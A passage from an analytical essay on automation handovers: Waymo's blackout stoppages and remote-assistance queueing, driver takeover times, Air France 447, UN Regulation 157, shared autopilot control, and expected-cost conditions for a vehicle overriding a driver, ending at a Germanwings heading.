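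Waymo (2026) explained what happened in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can go. They wait for the answer, which usually comes promptly. This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above usual, replies slowed, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

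Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of them, the car eventually resumed driving itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo cautioned that the total included stops for other reasons, such as congestion. Its first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and was now adapting them to a larger fleet.

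For these requests, the cars seem to have asked and then waited, as the first version of Friday did. But Waymo wrote in a February 2026 letter, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, that its cars resolve most of their own requests before an assistant replies, though evidently some cars at dark junctions did not.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also represented the city's police, fire and emergency departments, gave a harsher account. The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine's route to a burning building, and firefighters had to move a third at the substation. One public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

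Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. The largest number of incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended new rides but while the cars already out still had to get off the streets.

The city's figures could understate or overstate the harm from the stopped cars. Its staff were too busy to record every incident, and the city concedes it can't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Even so, the ambulance delay and the hotline calls are specific enough to show that the stopped cars did harm.

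Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. These failures are hard to separate because whether a car should wait depends on how quickly the company's staff will answer. A change in the staff's workload can therefore make a sensible software rule a bad one.

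### Why average demand is a poor guide to staffing

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). They don't watch particular cars. Each answers a request, typically within seconds, and then returns to a shared pool. Waymo told Markey in a letter that it tracks requests by city and time of day, and plans staffing using projected trips and mileage.

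A small pool of assistants can serve a large fleet because few cars normally need help at the same moment. Suppose a company has ten assistants who each take half a minute per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. The fleet makes 12 requests a minute on average. If the cars run into trouble independently, more than 20 requests will arrive in about one minute in a hundred, and the assistants will soon catch up.

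Now the power fails, and 200 cars ask about dark traffic lights over the next five minutes. With the usual requests, the assistants receive 52 a minute. The backlog grows by 32 a minute, so after five minutes 160 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait eight minutes. Even if no other car asks about a traffic light, the assistants need another 20 minutes to clear the backlog, because ordinary requests keep arriving.

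The extra 200 requests would barely change the month's total of more than 500,000. But a staff sized for the average load would fall behind, because the requests have a common cause and arrive together. The company would need 26 assistants instead of ten to answer them without a backlog, and most of the assistants would usually have little to do.

Real queues can be worse than this one. A car that gets its answer may have to send another request at the next junction where the lights are out. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, points out that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can add delays beyond those from a shortage of staff. Some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so answering requests in order of arrival might not have freed them. At a city hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption and said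 that the surge had also slowed its answers to the first-responder hotline, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*.

In the earlier example, such a surge is like r falling from 0.8 to 0.1 for every car at once. A car can't detect this from its own request until it has already waited. It needs to know how long the queue is, or have a time limit and a safe enough way to proceed.

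Waymo now has an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so that they can respond sooner. The company can now also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context. This reduces the number of requests, because one report about a district can replace hundreds of separate questions with the same cause. Marking a region as blacked out helps less when a surge has another cause, such as a flood or an evacuation.

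Outsiders can't easily judge how much spare capacity Waymo or its competitors have. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies it covered refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the power cut showed a need to regulate remote operations.

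### When a safe stop becomes a hazard

A car that stops in a traffic lane to ask for help shifts some of the risk to other people. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. In his view, a car counts as "level 4", meaning that it doesn't depend on a person to take over, if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help. If it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs in level 3, where a person must be ready to take over.

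Whether a car should wait depends on how the danger of moving compares with the harm from blocking the road. Suppose that blocking a quiet street for one minute does 1 unit of harm and a collision does 1,000,000. Suppose also that a car crossing a dark junction has a collision once in 100,000 crossings when unaided, and once in 500,000 with confirmation. Confirmation then prevents an average of 10 − 2 = 8 units of harm per crossing. On a quiet night, an answer that takes ten seconds is well worth the wait. In a blackout, the answer might take eight minutes, and each minute might do 3 units of harm because traffic is building up behind the car. Waiting would then do 24 units of harm, so the car should cross unaided.

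These figures are invented, and a different collision rate could reverse the result. If the unaided car had a collision once in 20,000 crossings, confirmation would be worth 48 and the car should wait. Confirmation is worth less if the assistants make mistakes. Markey's report cites a federal investigation of an incident in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information.

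A car that can reach the kerb does better to pull over and wait there. In Electric Elves terms this is a D step, since it does a little harm itself but makes the harm from waiting grow more slowly. The car has to do this early, because once it is surrounded by stationary traffic it may have nowhere to go.

The car may not know how much harm it is doing by waiting, because a lane that looks unimportant from inside the car may be an ambulance's only route. During the building fire on 20 December, the city sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. asking driverless car companies to avoid the area. A dispatcher then called Waymo about a car blocking the street and was still on hold at 5:53.

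According to Markey's report, several companies design their cars to stop, typically at the roadside, if they can't reach an assistant in time. The report notes that this assumes the car can leave the road without the assistant's help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of robotaxis freezing in place during an earthquake, flood or fire. Even if stopping is reasonable for one car, many stopped cars could block a road that people need for evacuation.

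### What regulators did

Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's rulemaking needed to address. San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, joint exercises with city agencies, and the release of data on where cars stop and for how long.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates the safety of driverless cars, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. It had started drafting them in 2024, so they were not only a response to the power cut. The Robot Report says that companies must direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official message. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV can now reduce a company's fleet, area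 or hours. Before, it could only suspend or revoke the permit.

The California Public Utilities Commission later asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and in August it approved an expansion of Waymo's service. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the San Francisco power cut. In its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the commission treated that objection as outside the scope of the review and left safe operation on the road to the DMV. Neither the commission nor the DMV appears to have published a finding on the cause of the stoppages.

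More disruption followed the power cut. In July 2026, the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

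The new rules also require companies to report "immobilizations", including whether several of their cars were immobilized at once and whether a car blocked emergency services. According to the Assembly's briefing, the DMV previously learned of such incidents only from social media and the news. But a stop counts as an immobilization only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The definition excludes a car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes, gets its answer and drives off by itself. It would also exclude more than 96% of the stops that Waymo counted during the power cut.

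## Handing control to a person who was not in control

A person who answers a machine's request at once may still not be ready to take over. A driver who has been reading, or a pilot who has watched an autopilot for hours, first has to work out what the machine was doing and what has gone wrong. In the model that Scerri and colleagues used, the quality of this person's decision starts low and rises as they catch up, but the harm from waiting rises too. A late handover therefore leaves the person little time to catch up, so they have to decide while their judgement is still poor.

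### The stages of a handover

Suppose a driver is reading her phone while her car drives itself along a motorway. The car detects a broken-down lorry ahead and cannot get round it alone. The handover then has six stages:

1. The car signals that she must take over.
2. She notices the signal.
3. She works out the situation: the lorry, its distance, her speed, and the traffic in the next lane.
4. She chooses whether to brake or change lanes.
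5. She puts down the phone, takes the wheel and acts.
6. She regains stable control, at a safe speed and distance.

People don't always go through these stages in order. A startled driver may grab the wheel or brake before understanding what is happening. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet ready hardly changes between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. The review therefore measures takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually define as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way.

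A considered manoeuvre and a panicked one can both cross that threshold, and some experiments require even less of the driver. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* measured the time until the driver pressed a "takeover" button. Pressing it shows that she noticed the signal, but she might press it without having seen the lorry.

### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

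Drivers tend to take control more slowly when they have more time to do so, by an average of 1.35 seconds in studies that compared a short time budget with a long one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers use the extra time to check their mirrors and adjust their position, so a slower takeover can be better. Less usefully, drivers also took 1.33 seconds longer when they were holding a device, and about 1.4 seconds longer when they could only see the signal to take over than when they could hear or feel it.

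Drivers are probably slower to take over than these averages suggest. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, and people were about a second faster the second time they took over. A real request may come after months without one. Only five of the studies used a real car. The averages also leave out participants who never reacted.

An average takeover time is a poor basis for a deadline because some drivers respond much more slowly. If takeover times followed a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, about one driver in 55 would need more than seven seconds to make a first input, and about one in 370 would need more than ten.

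Experiments commonly use a time budget of seven seconds, but Liang and colleagues cite studies in which drivers given that long still had low awareness of the situation. Researchers recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Where both a takeover time and a recommended budget were available, takeover took 2.65 seconds on average, and the budget left another 6.00 seconds after the driver's first input. With a much longer budget, a driver who sees nothing wrong may dismiss the early request as a false alarm.

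Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need to take over and add a buffer. This requires the car to detect the problem early enough, which some cars don't. In real-vehicle tests, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that two cars requested a takeover only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving their lane. Both figures are shorter than the shortest average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found.

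### The danger can grow after the driver takes over

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. The cars had level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the driver took over. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before.

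This doesn't mean that the drivers made things worse. They usually took over on their own initiative, presumably often because they had seen the gap shrinking, and braking takes time to have an effect. Wang and Zhou express this as

rate of change of time to collision = −1 + s · b / c²

where s is the gap, c is the closing speed and b is how fast braking reduces the closing speed. The time to collision starts to rise only when b exceeds c²/s. For a car 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, b must exceed 2.5 metres per second squared. If the driver spends two seconds working out what is happening, the gap falls to 20 metres and b must exceed 5, which is hard braking.

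Wang and Zhou estimate that half of these conflicts ended within about 2.1 seconds of the takeover, but about a quarter lasted more than five seconds. These drivers were already supposed to be watching the road. A driver who looks up from a phone would probably take longer, though the study did not test that.

### Losing track while the machine works

Automation changes what people practise and pay attention to. *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years* (Boy, 2020) describes how airline pilots went from controlling the aircraft's path to managing the systems that control it. A pilot who manages these systems well may have little recent practice at flying by hand, and may not have followed the details needed to take over.

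Eighteen experiments, mostly with students in simulated control tasks, compared lower and higher degrees of automation. While the automation worked, performance generally improved with more of it. In the nine experiments where the automation failed and people had to resume the task by hand, they tended to do worse when more of the task had been automated. The rank correlation between degree of automation and performance, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.51 in normal operation and −0.34 after a failure. People also tended to be less aware of the situation with more automation, though of the 11 experiments that measured this, four found no effect and two found the opposite.

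The trade-off appeared strongest where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. There, the correlation after a failure was −0.90. It is plausible that people who still choose the actions stay better prepared, but the correlation comes from only two experiments, which are not enough to establish this.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments of this kind can predict how people will perform in complex real systems. Research on cars is also more mixed than the usual warnings suggest. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road, while others found about the same mental workload as in manual driving.

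### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet with two co-pilots at the controls. The captain had left to rest a few minutes earlier. Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The flight computers detected that the readings disagreed and rejected them. The autopilot disconnected, and the automatic thrust control soon did too. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual stall protection, which prevents a pilot from raising the nose too far, however hard he pulls.

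The computers thus handed all of the flying to the pilots and removed a safeguard at the same moment, without clearly showing why. The cockpit displayed messages about the autopilot and the change of control mode, but none showing that the airspeed readings disagreed.

One co-pilot said "I have the controls" about a second after the autopilot disconnected. Most takeover studies measure response time, and his was excellent. But he then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. His colleague soon said that they had lost the speed readings, so the crew understood part of the problem. However, neither began the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which is essentially to set a known pitch and thrust.

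The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The probes had cleared within about a minute, but the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection.

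The stall warning also became misleading. The computers treated its data as invalid when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, and silenced it. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed rose and the warning came back.

The BEA attributed the crash to a chain of events, including the blocked probes, the inappropriate control inputs and the crew's failure to recognise the stall. It listed factors behind these events, including a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude, the pilots' surprise, and the lack of a clear display of the disagreement the computers had found. It also criticised the safety design's assumption that a crew would steady the aircraft before diagnosing the fault. This crew failed to steady it, which made the diagnosis harder.

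Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and landed safely, so the handover did not make the crash inevitable. But the aircraft could still fly normally when the computers handed it over, so a machine could in principle have held a steady pitch and thrust for a minute while the pilots worked out what was wrong.

### The waiting period in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, requires a car to keep driving during a handover. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed on motorway-type roads and the driver may look away. The speed limit for the system was originally 60 kilometres per hour, but amendments adopted in 2022 raised it to 130 and allowed automatic lane changes.

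The car must check that the driver is available before she is needed. It looks for signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls, and must find at least two kinds within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns her, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand".

After requesting that the driver take over, the car continues to drive and must make the signal more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not take over, the car begins a safe stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request started. It may begin the stop immediately if the car or its automated system has a severe failure. During the stop, it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, usually braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. Before a foreseeable event, such as a motorway exit, the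 car must issue the request early enough to finish the stop before getting there. These rules apply to a car that was driving itself, so stopping a manually driven car whose driver has become unresponsive requires a separate justification.

The regulation partly allows for the difference between a reaction and a takeover. If a driver only takes hold of the wheel after a request, automated control continues until the car confirms that she is attentive, mainly from the direction of her eyes or head. She can still take over at once by steering firmly. But a driver can look at the road without understanding what she sees, and a cabin camera cannot check stages three and four directly.

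Ten seconds is enough for nearly everyone in the log-normal example to make a first input, and is in the middle of the range that researchers recommend. The safe stop protects drivers who don't respond at all. Drivers who respond quickly but wrongly, as the co-pilot of flight 447 did, are the least protected.

A UN regulation drafted for adoption in June 2026 covers automated driving systems in general. It relies heavily on a "safety case", in which the manufacturer sets out the evidence that its system is safe.

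### Sharing control between pilot and autopilot

Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, argue that an autopilot that disconnects when it can no longer cope may bring the pilot back at the worst possible time. They propose tracking how much control the aircraft has left. A control surface such as the elevator, which raises or lowers the nose, can move only so far. When it reaches its limit, or "saturates", the autopilot can do no more with it. The remaining capacity is

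capacity = 1 − |current control input| / maximum control input

An elevator command at 80% of its maximum thus leaves a capacity of 0.2.

In their first design, the pilot still takes over all at once, but does so when an alert sounds because the capacity is changing unusually fast, by more than about three standard deviations from its normal behaviour. The researchers compared this alert with one at the moment of the anomaly and a late one. Participants used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target on a laptop screen. The anomaly made the simulated aircraft respond more slowly. Fifteen people faced a harsh version of the anomaly and three a mild one. The table shows how much the tracking error rose from the ten seconds before the anomaly to the ten seconds after it.

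| Alert | Harsh: delay of alert | Harsh: rise in error | Mild: delay of alert | Mild: rise in error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate | 0 s | 82 | 0 s | 209 |
| Based on capacity | 1.1 s | 26 | 6.2 s | 203 |
| Late | 5.5 s | 216 | 10 s | 196 |

In the harsh case, the alert based on capacity gave by far the smoothest handover. Over the whole flight, though, its average tracking error was 348 and the immediate alert's was 354, which is well within the uncertainty. The autopilot alone averaged 478. In the mild case, timing made no clear difference. The figure for the late alert in that case doesn't measure a handover, because participants took over about 11 seconds after the anomaly, when the ten-second window had already closed.

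Their second design shares control. The autopilot keeps flying, and the pilot tells it how far to hold back from the limits. Suppose the last quarter of the elevator's range is a reserve, so that the reserve begins at 75% of the maximum. When the autopilot wants to go beyond 75%, the command becomes

command = (what the autopilot wants + μ × 75%) / (1 + μ)

where μ is a number that the pilot sets with a lever. If the autopilot wants 95%, a μ of 1 gives 85% and a μ of 4 gives 79%. A higher μ keeps more capacity for the next problem, but the aircraft follows its planned path less closely. The pilot's job is to judge that trade-off.

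Ten participants from the first experiment tried this on a simulated F-16. Two failures cut the effectiveness of its controls to 20% and then 15% of normal. With the participants' help, the autopilot followed its path more closely and kept more capacity than three autopilots working alone, two of which did not respond properly to the second failure. It did even better when it also received an estimate of each failure's severity.

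However, the software supplied that estimate instead of the participants, with a fixed error, to represent a pilot who understood the situation. A sound and a coloured line also signalled each failure and its severity, and the participants had already learned suitable settings for such failures. The experiment therefore assumed much of the understanding that the crew of flight 447 lacked. Tracking capacity might not have helped that crew, since ice had blocked the sensors and the control surfaces were working normally.

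Eraslan and colleagues did not compare shared control with a well-timed handover, so their results don't show that sharing is better. Sharing spares the pilot from steering while still working out what has happened, but it depends on an autopilot that can keep flying in the meantime.

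## When a machine is justified in overriding manual control

A machine override takes a decision away from a person, at least for a moment. This conflicts with a principle engineers and regulators have held for decades, that the human must have final authority over the automation.

### Why the human should have final authority

The principle that the human operator must be in command comes largely from aviation. Billings argued for it in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), a NASA report that he later expanded into a book, *Aviation Automation* (1997). He started from the fact that US rules hold the pilot in command responsible for the safety of the flight and give that pilot almost unlimited authority to ensure it. Dekker, in *Human-centred automation for ATM*, recalls Billings arguing likewise that we will hold air traffic controllers responsible in the end, and that nobody can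 be responsible for something without full authority over it.

Billings also thought people could do things that computers of the time could not, such as picking out faint signals in noise, reasoning under uncertainty, and applying old experience to new problems. They may also know something that no sensor measures. One of his examples was the United Airlines DC-10 that came down at Sioux City in 1989. An engine had broken apart and destroyed the hydraulics that moved the flight controls. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. No designer had planned for that, and a machine that allowed only normal procedures would have been useless or harmful.

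Billings's version of the principle lets automation assume command, but only in situations defined beforehand, and the pilot must then be able to countermand it easily. He expected designers to propose that systems for avoiding terrain, other aircraft and dangerous winds should act by themselves, and he left open whether to permit this. Pilots of highly automated aircraft already asked what the automation was doing and why, and one of his worries was that too many independent actions could make them distrust it altogether.

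### The argument against an absolute rule

People who have authority over a machine don't always have the time or understanding to use it. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that an operator can fail to notice a danger, misunderstand it, or misjudge what will happen next. Even an operator who understands the situation may have too little time to act. They ask whether a machine that has detected such a failure should do nothing, on the assumption that the operator must have a good reason.

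Their answer depends on probabilities, and on whether the person has failed to act or is acting wrongly. The machine makes its judgements in a different order in each case. To help a driver who has failed to brake, it first judges that the traffic is dangerous and then checks whether the driver is responding, which is easy because the car already measures the brake pedal. To stop a driver from changing lanes into a faster car, it first has to work out that he is about to change lanes and then judge whether the change is safe.

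A driver's intentions are harder to measure than pedal use. In *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support*, Itoh describes simulator research in which truck drivers began to glance at the side mirror much more often about ten seconds before they changed lanes. These glances are a useful clue to a driver's intentions, but a driver can also look in the mirror without changing lanes.

### A warning or automatic braking

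Take the driver who has not braked although the car ahead is slowing sharply. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the machine's two judgements fail independently, so their probabilities multiply. The shares of accidents prevented are then

with a warning: P(danger recognised) · P(inaction recognised) · P(driver heeds the warning)

with automatic braking: P(danger recognised) · P(inaction recognised)

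Suppose, with invented figures, that the machine recognises the danger with probability 0.95 and the driver's inaction with probability 0.99, and that 70% of drivers heed a warning in time. A warning then prevents 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.70, or about 66% of accidents, and automatic braking prevents about 94%. The whole difference comes from drivers who ignore the warning or respond too late. The calculation treats the two kinds of recognition failure as independent, but this hardly matters, since the second figure would lie between 94% and 95% however they were related. It is more generous in assuming that automatic braking always prevents the accident, which isn't true on ice.

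The machine can also intervene when there is no danger. For a driver who is rightly doing nothing, the probability of this is

P(safe situation mistaken for danger) · P(inaction recognised)

A machine that mistakes 2% of safe situations for dangerous ones will respond needlessly in about 2% of safe situations, whether it warns the driver or brakes automatically, because the same mistaken judgement triggers both. A needless warning annoys the driver and may teach them to ignore the next one, while needless emergency braking may cause the car behind to hit this one.

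Sometimes the machine fails to detect that the driver is already braking. If it misses 1% of braking drivers, it intervenes needlessly in 0.95 × 0.01, or about 1%, of the dangerous situations in which the driver brakes. This does little harm, since a warning would only puzzle him and automatic braking would make him stop a little harder than he intended.

A machine can reduce false alarms by waiting to collect more information before it decides. But a later warning leaves the driver less time to react, whereas automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's reaction. Delaying the decision to make it more accurate therefore strengthens the case for braking automatically instead of warning the driver.

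### Soft and hard protection

When the driver is doing something wrong, a machine that acts has to act against him. Soft protection makes the steering wheel stiffer, and he can overpower it by turning harder. Hard protection cancels his steering, and he cannot. The formula for accidents prevented is the same for these two and for a warning:

P(manoeuvre recognised) · P(danger recognised) · P(driver gives up the manoeuvre)

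Under hard protection the last factor is 1. The probability of wrongly opposing a safe lane change is

P(manoeuvre recognised) · P(safe situation mistaken for danger)

The table uses more invented figures. The machine recognises the manoeuvre with probability 0.92 and the danger with probability 0.95, and mistakes 2% of safe situations for dangerous ones. A warning makes 70% of drivers give up the lane change, and a stiffer steering wheel makes 85% do so.

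| Form of help | Accidents prevented | Safe lane changes opposed | What the driver can do if the machine is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | 61% | 1.8% | Ignore it |
| Soft protection | 74% | 1.8% | Turn the wheel harder |
| Hard protection | 87% | 1.8% | Nothing |

Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that designers can easily reduce the 2%. Engineers tend to prefer false alarms to misses, and no single threshold suits both a cautious driver and a skilled one who accepts smaller gaps. One advantage of protection over a warning is that the driver may never notice a needless intervention. If he doesn't intend to change lanes, he won't turn the wheel and feel that it is stiff, so only a sound from the machine would alert him.

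Being prevented from changing lanes is usually a minor harm, but it can be fatal. Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる*, a Japanese text on whether machines can prevent accidents caused by human error, imagines a petrol tanker braking suddenly in front of a driver who can't stop in time. Changing lanes may be the only way to avoid hitting it, even with another car approaching from behind. Hard protection that responds only to the approaching car would keep the driver on course for the tanker. The danger it detected would be real, but blocking the lane change would still be the wrong decision. Inagaki therefore concludes that hard protection works well only if the machine's judgement is guaranteed to be free of error.

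### What drivers accept

In *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, Inagaki and Itoh (2006) tested both kinds of mistake with ten students in a driving simulator. The students drove at about 80 kilometres per hour while doing sums aloud, which made them less aware of the traffic. In one scenario, their lane was closed ahead, so they had to move over while a faster car was in their blind spot. In the other, the neighbouring lane was closed, and a car from that lane cut in front of them and braked hard. Each student met each hazard twice with every form of help. The table shows how many of the 20 encounters in each condition ended in a crash.

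| Hazard | No help | Spoken warning | Action by the machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car in the blind spot | 13 | 1 | 3 (steering cancelled) |
| Car cutting in | 7 | 2 | 0 (automatic braking) |

The students found automatic braking as acceptable as a warning. They found cancelled steering significantly less acceptable than a warning, although they rated the two as equally effective.

Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture from the group's simulator experiments that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do or couldn't do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. The simulated machine made no errors in judging the traffic or the driver, so false alarms can't explain the resistance. A real machine would make errors, and drivers would probably accept it less. The experiments also give little support to the idea that hard protection, such as cancelling the driver's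 steering, is safer than a warning. In one of them, slightly more crashes followed cancelled steering than warnings, though the numbers are too small to rank the two.

Surprise may explain some of the resistance. *Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) found that drivers accepted a machine's intervention as long as it could not surprise them. Automatic braking does what the driver would have done a moment later, but a steering wheel that no longer steers the car confuses them. If surprise is the problem, practice should help. In another simulator study, 42 people used an adaptive collision avoidance system over a month, and they trusted and understood it better with experience and training. A separate experiment with cars in blind spots found that drivers accepted hard protection as readily as soft protection, and that hard protection prevented more collisions than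 soft protection or a warning.

Soft protection depends on the driver interpreting it correctly, because a stiffer wheel signals that something is wrong without showing what it is. Itoh reports a test with ten drivers in several situations. In one situation, all ten crashed without help, four crashed with a warning and none crashed with soft protection. In another, seven crashed without help, none with a warning and one with soft protection. Itoh suggests that a driver who crashed despite the stiffer wheel had thought it concerned a distant car visible in the mirror, when the danger was a nearer car in the blind spot. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008), in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, likewise concluded that wrong reasoning under uncertainty can make soft protection less effective.

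### Conditions for a justified override

The expected-cost rule shows when acting is better than warning. Let q be the probability that the danger is real, given that the machine has detected one. Let s be the probability that the machine's action prevents the accident, and h the probability that a warning does. Acting then has an advantage of

q · (s − h) · C_accident − (1 − q) · (C_wrong action − C_wrong warning)

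The first part is the benefit of preventing more accidents, and the second is the extra harm from acting wrongly. For example, let q be 0.5, s 0.9 and h 0.7, and let the harm be 100 for an accident, 5 for wrong braking and 0.5 for a wrong warning. Acting has an advantage of 10 − 2.25 = 7.75, so the machine should brake. Changing one figure at a time shows what the override depends on.

**Too little time for a warning.** If drivers had more time and a warning prevented 88% of accidents, the advantage would fall to −1.25 and the machine should only warn. A designer can often give drivers more time by warning them earlier, but they may then rely on the alarm. In a simulator study that Itoh describes, distracted drivers followed a car that sometimes braked very hard. They hit it in 10 of 200 trials without an alarm, in none with an early alarm, and in 3 with an alarm timed to each driver's own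 braking habits. However, drivers with early alarms seemed to start braking when they heard the alarm instead of when the situation looked dangerous. An earlier experiment had found that such drivers braked late when the alarm failed. A designer who rejects automatic braking to keep drivers attentive may therefore still make them less attentive by warning them early.

**Severe harm.** A machine should not seize the wheel to prevent minor damage when doing so could cause a serious collision. If the accident were a scraped bumper with a cost of 20, the advantage of taking control would be −0.25. It also matters morally who would be harmed. A driver may choose to risk his own bumper, but he has a much weaker claim to final authority over a pedestrian's life.

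**Reliable detection.** With the original costs, acting is better than warning when q is above about 0.18. Even this threshold can be hard to reach for a detector of rare dangers. The machine must also correctly detect what the person is doing. A car that detects an obstacle but not that the driver is already steering round it may brake at the worst moment.

**A known safe action.** Even when the machine knows the person is wrong, it needs a better action to take. Billings required that automation never make the situation worse. Nobody can guarantee that, but some actions come much closer than others. Braking in a straight line usually makes a crash less severe even if it fails to prevent it, whereas swerving may put the car in someone else's path. If the penalty for a wrong swerve were 30 instead of 5, the advantage in the example would fall from 7.75 to −4.75.

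An override that would otherwise work may also fail because the person interferes with it. Suzuki, Wakasugi and colleagues (2024), in *A Study of the Effectiveness of Collision evasive lateral manoeuvre systems*, tested evasive steering in a simulator. The systems prevented more collisions than drivers did alone. But when the car began to steer by itself, some drivers held the wheel still and the car failed to avoid the obstacle. When the car instead waited for the driver to begin steering, it sometimes started too late.

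An override is justified only while the danger that prompted it lasts. Braking for a lorry doesn't justify choosing the driver's route afterwards. A long override also means returning control to someone who hasn't been in control, a problem that a two-second intervention largely avoids. Even so, the machine shouldn't return control abruptly. *A theoretical framework for designing human-centered automotive automation systems* (2018) argues that the way control passes between driver and machine can improve how they work together, even when the machine makes the final decision. If the driver is unconscious, the shortest responsible override may last until the car has stopped.

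**A way back to manual control.** After the machine has intervened, the driver may insist on his original action. Let v be the probability that he is right. If the driver is right, blocking him does some harm, C_block, and if he is wrong, letting him continue causes an accident. The machine should yield when

v · C_block > (1 − v) · C_accident

If blocking the driver only delays a lane change, and that harm is rated 1 against 100 for an accident, the machine should yield only when v is above 0.99. If blocking him could send him into the petrol tanker, the two harms are about equal and the machine should yield when v is above 0.5. The case for letting the driver take back control is therefore strongest when the override could itself be deadly, particularly if the machine can't detect that danger.

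The ability to cancel an override also has practical limits. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, observes that emergency braking lasts only a few seconds, and that a driver can hardly judge it wrong and cancel it in that time. The driver's main protection during such brief actions is that the override ends quickly. The ability to cancel matters more when an override lasts long enough for a person to assess it and respond.

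### Germanwings 9525

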